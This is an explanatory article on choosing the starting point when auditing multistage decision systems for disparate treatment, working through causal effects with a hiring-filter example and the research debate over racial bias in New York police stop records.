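# Choosing the starting point when auditing a multistage decision system for disparate treatment

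## The question and the two effects

An audit for disparate treatment tests whether a decision-maker would have treated a person differently had that person seemed to belong to another group, such as another race or the other sex. Regulators, courts and researchers ask this question about employers, lenders, police forces and hospitals, and about the software these organisations use. When one official makes one decision, the question is fully specified, even if it may be hard to answer. But large organisations often decide in stages, and the auditor must then specify the stage at which to imagine the change of group.

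Suppose a company fills senior posts from its own staff. Managers record appraisals of every employee. When posts open, a filter uses these records to drop the weaker candidates, and a ranking model scores the rest and shortlists some for interview. An employee from a minority group misses the shortlist and suspects discrimination, so the company brings in an auditor. Where should the auditor begin? One option is to switch the group marker in the files given to the ranking model and see whether the scores change. But the filter may have already dropped people it would have kept if their files had carried the majority's marker, and a test of the ranking model would not include them. Or managers may have marked good people down years before the filter ran.

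The auditor picks one stage as the audit's *starting point*, imagines the person's perceived group changing there, and takes everything earlier as given.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for US legislators, describes it as intentional harm. Intent does not require hostility. An employer may avoid a group out of dislike, or may practice what economists call statistical discrimination, using group membership as a rough guide to something else, such as likely productivity. Kline and Walters (2019) point out in *Audits as Evidence* that both are illegal in American employment.

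*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without adequate justification. The US Supreme Court first accepted the theory in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., where the company's job criteria disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the modern test with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. If applicants show that the rule excludes far more women than men, the employer can respond that workers have to reach the top shelves. The applicants can still win by showing that step stools would be enough.

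The line between the two theories matters more to American auditors than it did a few years ago, because the federal government has been retreating from disparate impact. A 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the commission announced an enforcement plan the same month that prioritizes disparate treatment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. The statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs can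 still sue over disparate impact, as an employment lawyer told SHRM, a human-resources association. But a federal complaint about a neutral-looking filter probably now stands a better chance if someone can show that the filter, or something before it, treated people differently by group, which makes the audit's starting point more important.

### Potential outcomes

To determine what a candidate lost because of perceived group, an auditor compares two *potential outcomes*. Y(b) is the decision on a file if the decider perceives the person as Black, and Y(w) is the decision on the same file if the decider perceives the person as white, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the notation of Kline and Walters, an employer has discriminated in handling an application when Y(w) ≠ Y(b). Nobody can observe both values for the same file on the same occasion, so auditors estimate averages over many people,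 written E for expected value.

An audit imagines changing a decider's perception of a person's race. An experimenter can't change the race itself, but can change the name on an application or, as *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) suggests, the word "white" or "Black" in a case file. Because each decider in a chain forms a separate perception, an auditor can choose where to start, and can imagine changing a later perception while leaving an earlier one alone, even if the two hardly ever differ in real records.

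Three more terms describe how other variables can come between group and outcome or otherwise relate to them. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) define these terms for epidemiologists in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, and the definitions apply to the company with little difficulty.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose the company recruited most of its group B candidates in a year with few vacancies. The year then affects both which group a candidate is likely to come from and every candidate's chance of success, so an auditor who ignores it will mistake the year's effect for an effect of group.

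A *mediator* is a variable on the path from cause to outcome. If the filter treats the groups differently, passing the filter is a mediator, because group affects who passes and passing affects who is shortlisted. An auditor who adjusts for a mediator removes part of the effect of group on the shortlist from the estimate.

A *collider* is a variable that two other variables both affect. Passing the filter is a collider if it depends on both group and record. Even if group and record are unrelated among all candidates, they become linked among those who passed. For example, if members of group B need a better record to pass, those who pass will have better records on average than the others who pass. Epidemiologists see the same pattern in studies of hospital patients, where two unrelated risk factors can look negatively associated because everyone in the sample is in hospital.

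These labels depend on the starting point. If the audit begins with the managers' appraisals, the record is a mediator, and adjusting for it hides whatever the managers did. If the audit begins at the ranking model, the record comes before the treatment, and the auditor should adjust for it. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about arrest reports, which come after the police officer's perception of race but before the prosecutor's. An auditor can therefore apply the familiar advice never to adjust for something the treatment has affected only after specifying which perception is the treatment.

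### The total effect and the controlled direct effect

Let M be the filter's decision (1 for pass, 0 for reject), and let Y now be the final result (1 for a place on the shortlist). M(b) is the decision the filter would make on a file marked Black. Y(b, 1) is the result the ranking model would give a file marked Black that had passed the filter.

The *total effect* changes the marker at the filter and lets every later stage respond:

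TE = E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

The first term is the share of people who would reach the shortlist if both the filter and the ranking model received their files marked Black. The second is the share if both received the same files marked white. The total effect counts places lost at either stage.

The *controlled direct effect* sets the filter's result by hand and changes only the marker that the ranking model receives:

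CDE(m) = E[Y(b, m) − Y(w, m)]

With m = 1, the auditor lets everyone through the filter and checks whether the ranking model then favours one marker over the other. With m = 0, nobody passes the filter or reaches the shortlist, so the effect is zero however biased the ranking model is.

As it stands, the formula for CDE(1) averages over everyone, including people whom the filter in fact rejected. Often the auditor has no files for them, or no interest in how the ranking model would have scored people it was never going to see. The average can instead run over those who really did pass:

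E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

The bar means "among people for whom". Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, define this quantity for civilians whom the police have detained, though they are mainly interested in total effects, which also include bias in the decision to detain. Gaebler and colleagues call the same quantity the second-stage effect and centre their framework on it. The effect among everyone and the effect among those who passed the filter are equal if the ranking model treats the marker the same way in every kind of file. Otherwise they can differ, because the filter changes the mix of files.

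Both versions switch the marker while keeping the people the same. Comparing the success rates of the Black and white candidates who passed does not do this, because the two groups contain different people.

### One company, worked through

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 candidates, and managers have rated 40 in each group strong, 40 middling and 20 weak. The filter passes everyone with a strong rating and nobody with a weak one. It passes all of group A's middling candidates but only half of group B's. The ranking model has no access to the group marker or to anything that could stand in for it. It shortlists 50% of the strong candidates who reach it and 25% of the middling ones. It applies a fixed standard and has no set number of places to fill, so shortlisting one person never takes a place from another.

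| | Strong | Middling | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in each group | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Group A, past the filter | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Group A, on the shortlist | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Group B, past the filter | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Group B, on the shortlist | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

An audit that starts at the ranking model covers the 60 group B candidates who reach it, 25 of whom make the shortlist. If all 60 markers were switched to A, the same 25 would make it, because the model never uses the marker. The ranking model's effect for group B is therefore 0.

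If the group B files had carried A markers at the filter, all 40 middling candidates would have passed it, and 10 of them would have reached the shortlist instead of 5. Group B would have had 30 places instead of 25, so its loss from the filter onwards is 5 percentage points.

The ranking model treats the two groups alike within each rating, shortlisting 50% of strong candidates and 25% of middling ones. But the overall rates differ. Of the candidates who reached the model, 30 out of 80 As made the shortlist (37.5%), compared with 25 out of 60 Bs (41.7%). An auditor who has only the model's own data, as is common, could therefore wrongly conclude that it favours group B by about four points. The gap arises because passing the filter is a collider. The filter rejected half of the middling Bs, so two-thirds of the Bs who reached the model were strong, compared with half of the As.

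The repair works because the ranking model uses only the rating. With real data, an auditor has to make a similar assumption, namely that among people who reached the stage with the same recorded facts, perceived group is unrelated to how the decider would treat them. Gaebler and colleagues call this subset ignorability.

The audit can also start one stage earlier, at the appraisals. Suppose that 20 of the group B employees rated middling had done strong work, and that their managers would have rated them strong had they belonged to group A. With unbiased appraisals, group B would have had 60 strong candidates, 20 middling and 20 weak. If the filter treated them as it treats group A, 80 would pass. The ranking model would then shortlist 30 of the strong and 5 of the middling, or 35 in total. Measured from the appraisals, group B has therefore lost 10 points.

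The effect on group B is therefore 0, 5 or 10 points, depending on the starting point. Every number in the table would be the same whether or not the managers were biased, so an auditor cannot detect the extra loss from the logs of the filter and the ranking model. To measure the 10-point effect, an auditor needs separate evidence about the appraisals, such as a measure of performance that the managers did not produce.

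### Which effect suits which question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the case for having both kinds of effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001 (Pearl, 2013). In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A health authority that wants to know whether the drug helps the population, given how people actually take aspirin, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin.

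Another of Pearl's examples is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which also raises the risk of thrombosis. Here the direct effect is more useful for science because it reflects a stable biological relationship. The total effect varies with how likely the women would be to become pregnant without the pill.

The company fits this pattern fairly well. A vendor that sells the ranking model to many employers, each with a different filter, has reason to want the controlled direct effect, because a result that depends on one customer's filter will not apply to the others. A company deciding whether to replace the model also has reason to want it. But if the company wants to know how much its whole process has disadvantaged group B, or what it would take to remedy that, the controlled direct effect is the wrong measure, and an estimate of zero for the ranking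 model could do real harm by falsely reassuring the company.

According to Pearl, discrimination suits are about direct effects. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling, Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, in which a US appeals court asks whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl takes "everything else" to include the applicant's qualifications, so any influence of sex or race on those qualifications is excluded. This is reasonable when applicants bring their qualifications from outside, but much less so when the "qualification" is a rating given by the same employer's managers. The court's phrase does not specify the stage at which everything else is held the same, and the answer for group B depends on that stage. The loss is 0 if it is the ranking and 5 if it is the filter.

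A deeper disagreement is whether everything else should be held equal at all. Some scholars, among them Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, hold that a racial category partly consists of the things that go along with it, such as neighbourhood or language, so a comparison that equalises all of them is no longer about race. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts much of this but denies that it rules out causal measurement. A researcher can let the associated traits differ between the groups, hold them all equal, or hold only some equal, and each version is a well-defined causal effect that a randomised experiment can recover. The choice changed the result in Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning. Hispanic voters showed a preference for a Hispanic candidate when other traits varied as they do between the groups, but no detectable preference when all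 other traits were equal.

Leavitt's choice is about which traits change along with race when a decision-maker sees a file, while the choice of starting point is about when the change happens. An auditor can make one choice without making the other. Neither can be settled statistically, so the auditor has to base both on the purpose of the audit.

### Why the difference is not an indirect effect

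Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not in general give the filter's contribution, the *indirect effect*, even though the total effect covers everything from the filter onwards and the controlled direct effect covers only the ranking model. The subtraction happens to work in the example above (5 minus 0 is 5).

In a variant of this example, the only change is that the ranking model sees the marker and shortlists 10% of group B's middling candidates, compared with 25% of group A's. It still shortlists half of the strong candidates from each group and none of the weak ones. Group B now gets 22 places. It would get 30 with A markers at both stages, so the total effect is a loss of 8 points.

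The controlled direct effect with everyone past the filter, CDE(1), is a loss of 6 points, because 40 middling candidates would each have their chances cut by 15 percentage points. (Among the 60 group B candidates who actually passed, only 20 are middling, so the loss is 5 points, the difference between the two averages described earlier.) Subtracting 6 from 8 seems to leave the filter responsible for 2 points. But the auditor could instead subtract CDE(0), which is always zero in a chain like this one, and that would attribute all 8 points to the filter.

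Pearl proposed a different pair of definitions, which he called *natural* effects. They leave each person's mediator at the value it would have taken anyway under one of the two groups, where the controlled effect sets it to the same value for everyone:

Natural direct effect = E[Y(b, M(w)) − Y(w, M(w))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(w, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

To illustrate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines a law that stops employers from learning an applicant's sex, so any remaining disparity must come through the other path. For the company, this means hiding group membership from the ranking model and leaving the filter unchanged. Group B would then get 25 places, 5 short of 30, so the natural indirect effect is a loss of 5 points. The natural direct effect is a loss of 6. Both effects answer reasonable questions, but they add up to a loss of 11 points, while the total effect is a loss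 of 8.

The surplus of 3 comes from the 20 middling Bs whom the filter rejects. If they had been treated as members of group A, they would have won 5 places. The filter takes away all 5, and the ranking model would have taken away 3 of the same 5 if the 20 had reached it. Either stage alone is enough to lose group B those 3 places, so both stages' effects include them in full. Statisticians call this *interaction*, meaning that the size of one stage's effect depends on what the other stage does. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes an extreme case from a book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient gets better.

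The problem arises even with complete data. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, constructed two artificial populations with a randomised treatment and no confounding. Subtraction gave the right answer only in the population where they had also ruled out interaction within any individual. Real data cannot confirm that condition, because with three yes-or-no variables there are 64 ways a person might respond, and an analyst observes only eight proportions. Natural effects present a related difficulty, since measuring them requires knowing what the filter would have done with the same person under the other marker. Controlled effects are easier to measure by experiment because an auditor can set both the marker and the filter's result, for example by sending test files straight to the ranking model.

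The same caution applies to comparisons between starting points. In the original example, where the ranking model was blind, the loss was 10 points from the appraisals onwards and 5 from the filter onwards. If the company corrected the appraisals and kept its biased filter, group B would go from 25 places to 32.5 on average, a gain of 7.5 rather than the 5-point difference between the two losses. The gain is larger because an unfair middling rating does more damage when the filter throws out half of the Bs who have one.

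## Police use of force: records that begin only after a stop

Researchers who study police violence from official records are in much the same position as an auditor who has only the ranking model's data. An officer may see hundreds or even thousands of civilians in a shift but has to record only those the police stop. The stop works like the company's filter, except that being selected is now a disadvantage. If officers apply different standards when stopping Black and white people, the two groups in the records will already differ before anyone uses force.

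*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Roland Fryer, 2019) found that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some form of non-lethal force in their interactions with police. Controlling for context and civilian behaviour reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Fryer found no racial difference in shootings by officers, with or without controls.

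Part of the evidence on non-lethal force comes from the New York Police Department's "Stop, Question and Frisk" database, which holds about five million pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013, so that analysis starts at the stop. The analysis of shootings in Houston starts later, at the arrest. As Sethi explains in *On Arrest Filters and Empirical Inferences*, Fryer compared the shootings with a sample of arrests on charges where lethal force is more likely to be justified, such as attempted capital murder of an officer. But the police choose whom to arrest and what to charge them with. If they bring such charges against Black suspects on weaker grounds, the sample will contain more Black people who posed little danger, and shootings of Black suspects will look too rare relative to arrests.

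The economists Steven Durlauf and James Heckman (2020) criticised the study in a comment published under the same title. Fryer (2020) summarises their comment in three points in *A Response to Steven Durlauf and James Heckman*. They believe that a direct regression cannot justify conclusions about the presence or absence of discrimination. They note that contacts between police and civilians themselves result from choices, and suggest modelling those contacts. They are also sceptical of any analysis that relies on police officers' own accounts.

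Fryer conceded in the 2019 article that it is difficult to understand whether there is selection into police data, and put solving the problem outside the article's scope. But in a companion paper, *Reconciling Results on Racial Differences in Police Shootings* (2018), Fryer maintains that regression can recover the effect of race if race is "as good as randomly assigned" once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded facts. Better controls would be enough if stop records met this condition, but the political scientists Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that the records fail to meet it whenever officers discriminate in deciding whom to stop.

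### Starting at the encounter

Knox and colleagues move the starting point back to the moment when an officer sees a civilian, which they call an encounter whether or not it leads to a stop. They then imagine replacing the civilian with one of another race, while keeping the location, time of day and criminal activity the same. The replacement differs in all the traits that make up race in the officer's eyes, which might include skin tone, dialect and clothing. The analyst has to specify which traits count.

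Substituting one person for another avoids the question of what someone's life would have been like had that person been born into another race. The corresponding experiment is easy to describe, though nobody is likely to run it at scale. *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias* (Knox and Mummolo, 2020) describes a version in which researchers randomly send white and minority civilians into existing police beats, have them all act in the same prescribed way, and record what the officers do.

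Both papers acknowledge that starting at the encounter also has a drawback, because it takes as given how many officers a city sends to each neighbourhood. If commanders sent most officers to Black neighbourhoods but the officers treated everyone they saw even-handedly, such an audit would find no bias.

Knox and colleagues draw the process as a causal graph with four variables. An arrow runs from the civilian's race to the stop, and another from the stop to the use of force. A third runs directly from race to force, because an officer may treat people differently after stopping them. The fourth variable, the officer's state of mind (such as suspicion or a sense of threat), has arrows to both the stop and the use of force, but the records don't capture it.

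The stop is therefore both a mediator and a collider, like passing the company's filter. If officers need stronger suspicion to stop a white person than a Black person, the white people they stop will have aroused more suspicion on average, so officers will tend to use more force against them. This raises the recorded rate of force against white people, which at least partly offsets the effect of any bias against Black people.

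### Four kinds of encounter

To work out how large the distortion is, Knox and colleagues sort encounters into *principal strata*, which are classes defined by what the officer would do about a civilian of either race. With M(b) and M(w) now standing for the officer's decision to stop a Black or a white civilian in that scene, there are four strata:

| Stratum | M(b) | M(w) | Who appears in the stop records |
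|---|---|---|---|
| Always-stop | 1 | 1 | Civilians of both races |
| Anti-minority racial stop | 1 | 0 | Black civilians only |
| Anti-white racial stop | 0 | 1 | White civilians only |
| Never-stop | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

An officer who sees an assault will probably intervene whatever the suspect's race, so this is an always-stop encounter. Jaywalking leaves more room for discretion. If the officer would stop a Black jaywalker but not a white one, the encounter belongs to the anti-minority stratum. In New York's records, stops under the vague category of "furtive movements" seem to have been of this kind. Anti-white stops might occur when a white person looks out of place in a mostly Black neighbourhood and an officer suspects a drug purchase. Knox and colleagues think these are rare and assume there are none. As a check, they dropped every stop for a suspected drug transaction and got similar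 results.

Under the assumption, every stop of a white civilian is an always-stop, but stops of Black civilians come from more than one stratum. Because the records show only what the officer did, nobody can tell which stratum a particular stop of a Black civilian belongs to.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that officers have 1,000 encounters with Black civilians and 1,000 with white civilians. In each group, 50 people are committing assault, 150 are jaywalking and 800 are doing nothing of interest to police. Officers stop everyone committing assault, but among jaywalkers they stop only the Black ones. In assault stops, they use force against 50% of Black civilians and 40% of white civilians. They use force against 10% of the Black jaywalkers they stop. If they also stopped white jaywalkers, they would use force against 5% of them.

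| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for assault | 50 | 50 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 150 | 0 |
| Uses of force after assault | 25 | 20 |
| Uses of force after jaywalking | 15 | 0 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 40% |
| Force per encounter | 4% | 2% |

These officers are biased against Black people both in stopping them and in using force. But an analyst with only the stop records would find that officers use force half as often against the Black people they stop as against the white people they stop, and might conclude that the officers are biased against white people. Knox and colleagues call this comparison of force rates among people stopped, with or without controls, the *naive estimator*. In this example, it gives −20 percentage points.

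The causal effects are all far from −20 points. Across all encounters, the total effect of being Black is 4% minus 2%, or 2 points. Many studies instead aim to estimate the total effect among the stopped, which compares what would happen to a Black civilian and a white civilian in each scene that led to a recorded stop. In the 100 assaults, the difference is 50% minus 40%, or 10 points. In the 150 jaywalking stops, it is also 10 points, 10% minus zero, because the officer would have let a white jaywalker go. The average is therefore 10 points.

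The controlled direct effect among the stopped is smaller. It assumes that the officer has to stop the white jaywalker too, so the difference in those 150 scenes is 10% minus 5%, or 5 points. Averaging over these scenes and the assaults, where the difference is 10 points, gives 7 points.

### Why better controls don't fix it

If the records listed the offence, the analyst could compare assault stops across races and correctly find a gap of 10 points. But there would be no white stops for jaywalking to compare with, and an analyst who used other white stops instead would again be comparing stops for different offences.

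If officers stop anyone because of race, no set of controls can remove the bias from an estimate of race's total effect on force among people who were stopped. A Black jaywalker stopped because of race should be compared with a white jaywalker who is not stopped and experiences no force. Stopped white civilians can't substitute for that person, however closely the analyst matches them on age, precinct and behaviour. This error is *post-treatment bias*, which comes from adjusting for, or selecting on, something the treatment has already affected. Earlier researchers worried mainly about a separate problem, *omitted-variable bias*, which comes from failing to adjust for something that influenced the decision and differs between groups.

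The controlled direct effect is a little easier to estimate, because it doesn't depend on whether the officer would have stopped a white civilian. But Knox and colleagues argue that an analyst can estimate it only by assuming that, among stops with the same recorded facts, always-stops and racial stops are equally likely to end in force. They find this highly implausible in policing, where the suspicion that leads an officer to stop someone also makes the officer more willing to use force. Officers' written accounts don't help much, because officers have legal reasons to distort them. Researchers later debated whether the controlled direct effect needs an assumption this strong, in an exchange over subset ignorability.

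### Correcting the estimate

The size of the distortion depends on ρ (the Greek letter rho), the share of recorded minority stops that officers would not have made had the civilian been white. In the example ρ is 150 out of 200, or 0.75. For the total effect among stopped minority civilians, the correction is simple:

Total effect among stopped minority civilians = naive estimate + ρ × (force rate among stopped white civilians)

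In the example, the formula gives −20 + 0.75 × 40 = 10 points. The naive estimator compares the force rate across all 200 stops of Black people with the white rate of 40%. For three-quarters of those stops, the correct comparison rate is zero, so the formula adds back three-quarters of 40, or 30 points.

The analyst can only calculate bounds on the total effect among everyone stopped, white civilians included, because this average also depends on how often officers would have used force had the white people they stopped been Black. Since all the white stops are always-stops, the analyst needs the Black force rate in always-stops, but the records give only the rate for both kinds of Black stop combined. At one extreme, officers used force equally often in both kinds, and the rate in always-stops is 20%. At the other, all 40 uses of force against Black civilians happened in the 50 assault stops,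 and the rate is 80%. The total effect among the stopped is therefore between 4 and 16 points. This range is wide, but it contains the true answer of 10 and rules out any bias against white people.

The method needs four assumptions. Every use of force must follow a stop and be recorded. No one may be stopped only because they are white. Force must be at least as likely in always-stops as in racial stops. This would hold if, for example, officers used force at least as often against assailants as against jaywalkers. Finally, among encounters with the same recorded facts, the circumstances in which officers meet minority and white civilians must be objectively alike.

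The last of these assumptions is a strong one, and Knox and colleagues do not claim that it holds in New York. It fails, for example, if patrols in minority neighbourhoods carry heavier weapons and the analyst does not adjust for this. Testing it requires data on people whom the police did not stop. Without the assumption, the range of possible effects is too wide to be informative. Knox and colleagues argue that other studies of stop records already rely on it, and get the wrong answer even if it is true.

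### New York's stop records, re-estimated

Stop records contain almost no information about ρ, so Knox and colleagues had to take it from two other studies. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007) compared New York stops with the previous year's arrests of each racial group, by precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculated that this analysis implies 32% of stops of Black civilians and 35% of stops of Hispanic civilians were racial stops. Goel, Rao and Shroff found that stops of white civilians turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than similar stops of Black civilians, which suggests that officers were stopping Black people on weaker grounds. Their result implies a ρ of at least 0.34 for Black civilians.

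Two quite different methods agree closely, which is reassuring. Both figures may be too low, since past arrests can also reflect discrimination. However, the 32% comes from stops in 1998 and 1999, and Knox and colleagues apply it to stops made between 2003 and 2013.

Knox and colleagues also found a problem in Fryer's analysis of the more severe kinds of force. His analysis of handcuffing, for instance, dropped every stop in which officers had used some lesser force, when it should have counted them as stops without handcuffing. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues restored these stops before making their own estimates.

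The table gives Knox and colleagues' estimates of the total effect among the stopped for Hispanic civilians compared with white civilians, in extra uses of force per 1,000 stops. The estimates adjust for many recorded facts, including precinct, year and the civilian's behaviour.

| At least this much force | Naive estimate | Bounds with ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the civilian | 15.4 | 78.9 to 88.3 |
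| Push to a wall | 2.4 | 22.2 to 25.8 |
| Handcuffs | 0.4 | 13.0 to 15.3 |
| Weapon drawn | −0.1 | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| Weapon pointed | −0.3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

For Black civilians, the naive estimate for handcuffing is 3.9 extra cases per 1,000 stops, and the corrected figure is at least 15.5. The article's original table gave a lower bound of 16.6. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) explain in a *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for Black civilians as well, instead of the 0.32 they had reported. The lower bound rises linearly with ρ, so it can be recalculated directly. For any force against Black civilians, it falls from about 87 to about 81.5 per 1,000, compared with a naive estimate of 23.5. The error does not change the article's conclusions. An earlier *Erratum* (2020) had corrected the text's lower bound for pushing Hispanic civilians to a wall from 26 to 22 per 1,000, which matches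 the table.

Black and Hispanic civilians experienced force 779,894 times in these records. The naive method implies that about 10% of these cases, or 75,000, would not have happened had the civilians been white. The corrected estimate is 39%, or roughly 307,000 cases.

That increase comes entirely from ρ, a number from outside the data. The 39% includes every use of force that followed a racial stop, even if the officer would have treated a white person just as roughly after stopping them, so a police department can't use it to determine whether its officers are biased once a stop has begun. Knox and colleagues point out that this distinction matters for reform. If the bias is mostly in the stops, the department should probably cut down on unnecessary stops, but if it is mostly in the decision to use force, the department may need a completely different policy.

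### A ratio in place of an average among the stopped

In *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022) accept that the naive estimator is misleading, but they also warn against using the total effect among the stopped. A racial stop enters the records only if the civilian belongs to the targeted race, so the weight of each stratum in the average depends on how many people of each race the police encounter.

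One of their examples gives a perverse result. In every 100,000 encounters, only 1,000 are with Black civilians. The officer would stop anyone in 10% of encounters, only a Black civilian in 6%, and only a white civilian in 5%. After a stop, the chance of force is 11% for Black civilians and 10% for white civilians. On average, then, officers are slightly biased against Black people at both stages, and being Black raises the chance of force by 0.26 percentage points across all encounters.

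But the records would contain 4,950 anti-white racial stops and only 60 anti-Black ones, simply because nearly everyone the police met was white. The total effect among the stopped works out at −2.6 points, as if being Black protected people from force. (The paper prints −0.0039, which is the weighted sum before dividing by the total weight. The sign is the same.)

This reversal can't happen if, as Knox and colleagues assume, there are no anti-white stops. Zhao and colleagues reply that this partly assumes the conclusion. If officers never stop a white person they would have let pass had that person been Black, discrimination in stops can only add to the force that Black people experience.

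They propose estimating the *causal risk ratio* instead, which is the chance of force if the civilian in an encounter is Black, divided by the chance if the civilian is white. It covers all encounters, including those that leave no record:

Causal risk ratio = (ratio of force rates among the stopped) × (Black-to-white ratio in stops) ÷ (Black-to-white ratio in encounters)

In the jaywalking example, the force rates among stopped civilians are 20% for Black civilians and 40% for white civilians, a ratio of 0.5. There are four Black stops for every white one, while encounters are evenly split. The causal risk ratio is therefore 0.5 × 4 ÷ 1 = 2, which agrees with the 4% and 2% in the table. The analyst needs to know the racial mix of encounters, but not what fraction of them end in a stop. The method doesn't require the assumptions about anti-white stops or about always-stops being more violent.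 It still assumes that officers meet Black and white civilians in comparable situations.

In the New York data, the naive ratio is 1.29, meaning that among people the police stopped, Black people were 29% more likely than white people to experience force. The corrected ratio is between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which outside survey supplies the racial mix of encounters.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Knox and colleagues. Going from 1.29 to 13.6 requires that officers be about ten times as likely to stop a Black person as a white person, among the people they see. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a ρ of 0.32 means officers are only about one and a half times as likely to do so (1 ÷ 0.68), which would give a causal risk ratio of about 1.9. Both teams used the same stop records, so they disagree almost entirely about what happens before the records begin.

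The lower ratio seems closer to the effect of race within an encounter. Gelman, Fagan and Kiss compared stops within precincts and adjusted for differences in arrests. Zhao and colleagues' main estimates do neither, and their two surveys don't count encounters. One covers residents of the New York metropolitan area, which is larger than the city, and the other is a national survey of people's contacts with the police. Using residents as the benchmark in effect starts the audit before the patrols go out. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will see more Black people than a count of residents would suggest, and the formula will count the extra stops as discrimination by officers on the street.

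Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys are crude approximations and that missing controls may have inflated the result, though they think it highly implausible that missing controls explain the whole result. They also ran the analysis by precinct, using census data. The adjusted ratios were almost always much larger than the naive ones, and most of the highest were in wealthy parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. But few Black people live in some of these precincts, and many of the people officers see there may live elsewhere. When they assumed that one encounter in ten was with someone from the wider city, the most extreme ratios shrank.

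### Counting the people who walk on

Better data on encounters that end without a stop would narrow this disagreement. With a count of all encounters by race, under comparable conditions, an analyst could multiply each group's force rate per stop by its stop rate and compute the difference between the groups. In the jaywalking example, 20% × 20% minus 40% × 5% gives the correct total effect of 2 percentage points. The analyst could also calculate ρ instead of borrowing it.

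Knox and colleagues suggest collecting such data on highways, where speed cameras already photograph passing cars. Researchers could take a random sample of these cars and use the number plates to find out which the police stopped, and whether a ticket, a search or force followed. They could also record most of what an officer would have seen before deciding whether to stop the car, including its speed and condition and the driver's apparent race and age. These details would make it more plausible that the researchers are comparing similar encounters.

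The camera data would give the total effect across all encounters and among stopped minority drivers, but only bounds on the effect among all stopped drivers. They would not give the controlled direct effect among stopped drivers, because a camera can't record an officer's suspicion or temper. Shootings would probably be too rare to study this way.

Another approach is to infer who is missing from the records. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* estimates the racial mix of people at risk of arrest in Chicago and Seattle, using large differences in how readily officers make arrests. Black civilians made up 56% of those arrested but only about 49% of those at risk of arrest. Correcting for this doubled the estimated racial disparity in force. The result supports the claim that selection hides part of the disparity, using data from other cities and without relying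 on New York's ρ.

New York has since begun to record more encounters under its How Many Stops Act. In the first year of data, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*, 98% of documented encounters were at the lowest level police use to classify them. Officers were significantly more likely to approach Black people than white people at every level, and the disparities were larger in precincts with more white residents. These records begin earlier than the old stop reports, but they still begin with an officer's decision to approach someone, so they omit people whom officers see and leave alone.

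## Prosecutors' charging decisions: starting at the second decider

In police use-of-force data, the officer who decides whom to stop also decides whether to use force, and the same unrecorded suspicion can drive both decisions. In criminal charging, a police officer arrests someone and writes an incident report, then a different person, the prosecutor, reads the report and decides whether to press charges. An auditor of the prosecutor's decisions still has incomplete data, because people the officer let go never become cases. But Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that the auditor can still determine whether the prosecutor discriminates, even if the arrests were discriminatory in ways that nobody can reconstruct.

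### Two perceptions of race

Gaebler and colleagues use D for the officer's perception of the person's race, formed during the encounter, and Z for the prosecutor's perception, formed from the file.

The officer perceives the person's race (D), makes the arrest (M) and writes the report. The prosecutor then perceives race from the file (Z) and decides on charges (Y). D may affect both the arrest and the report, but Z can't affect either, because both happen before the prosecutor sees the file. An auditor studying the prosecutor can therefore limit the sample to arrested people and adjust for the report's contents without introducing post-treatment bias.

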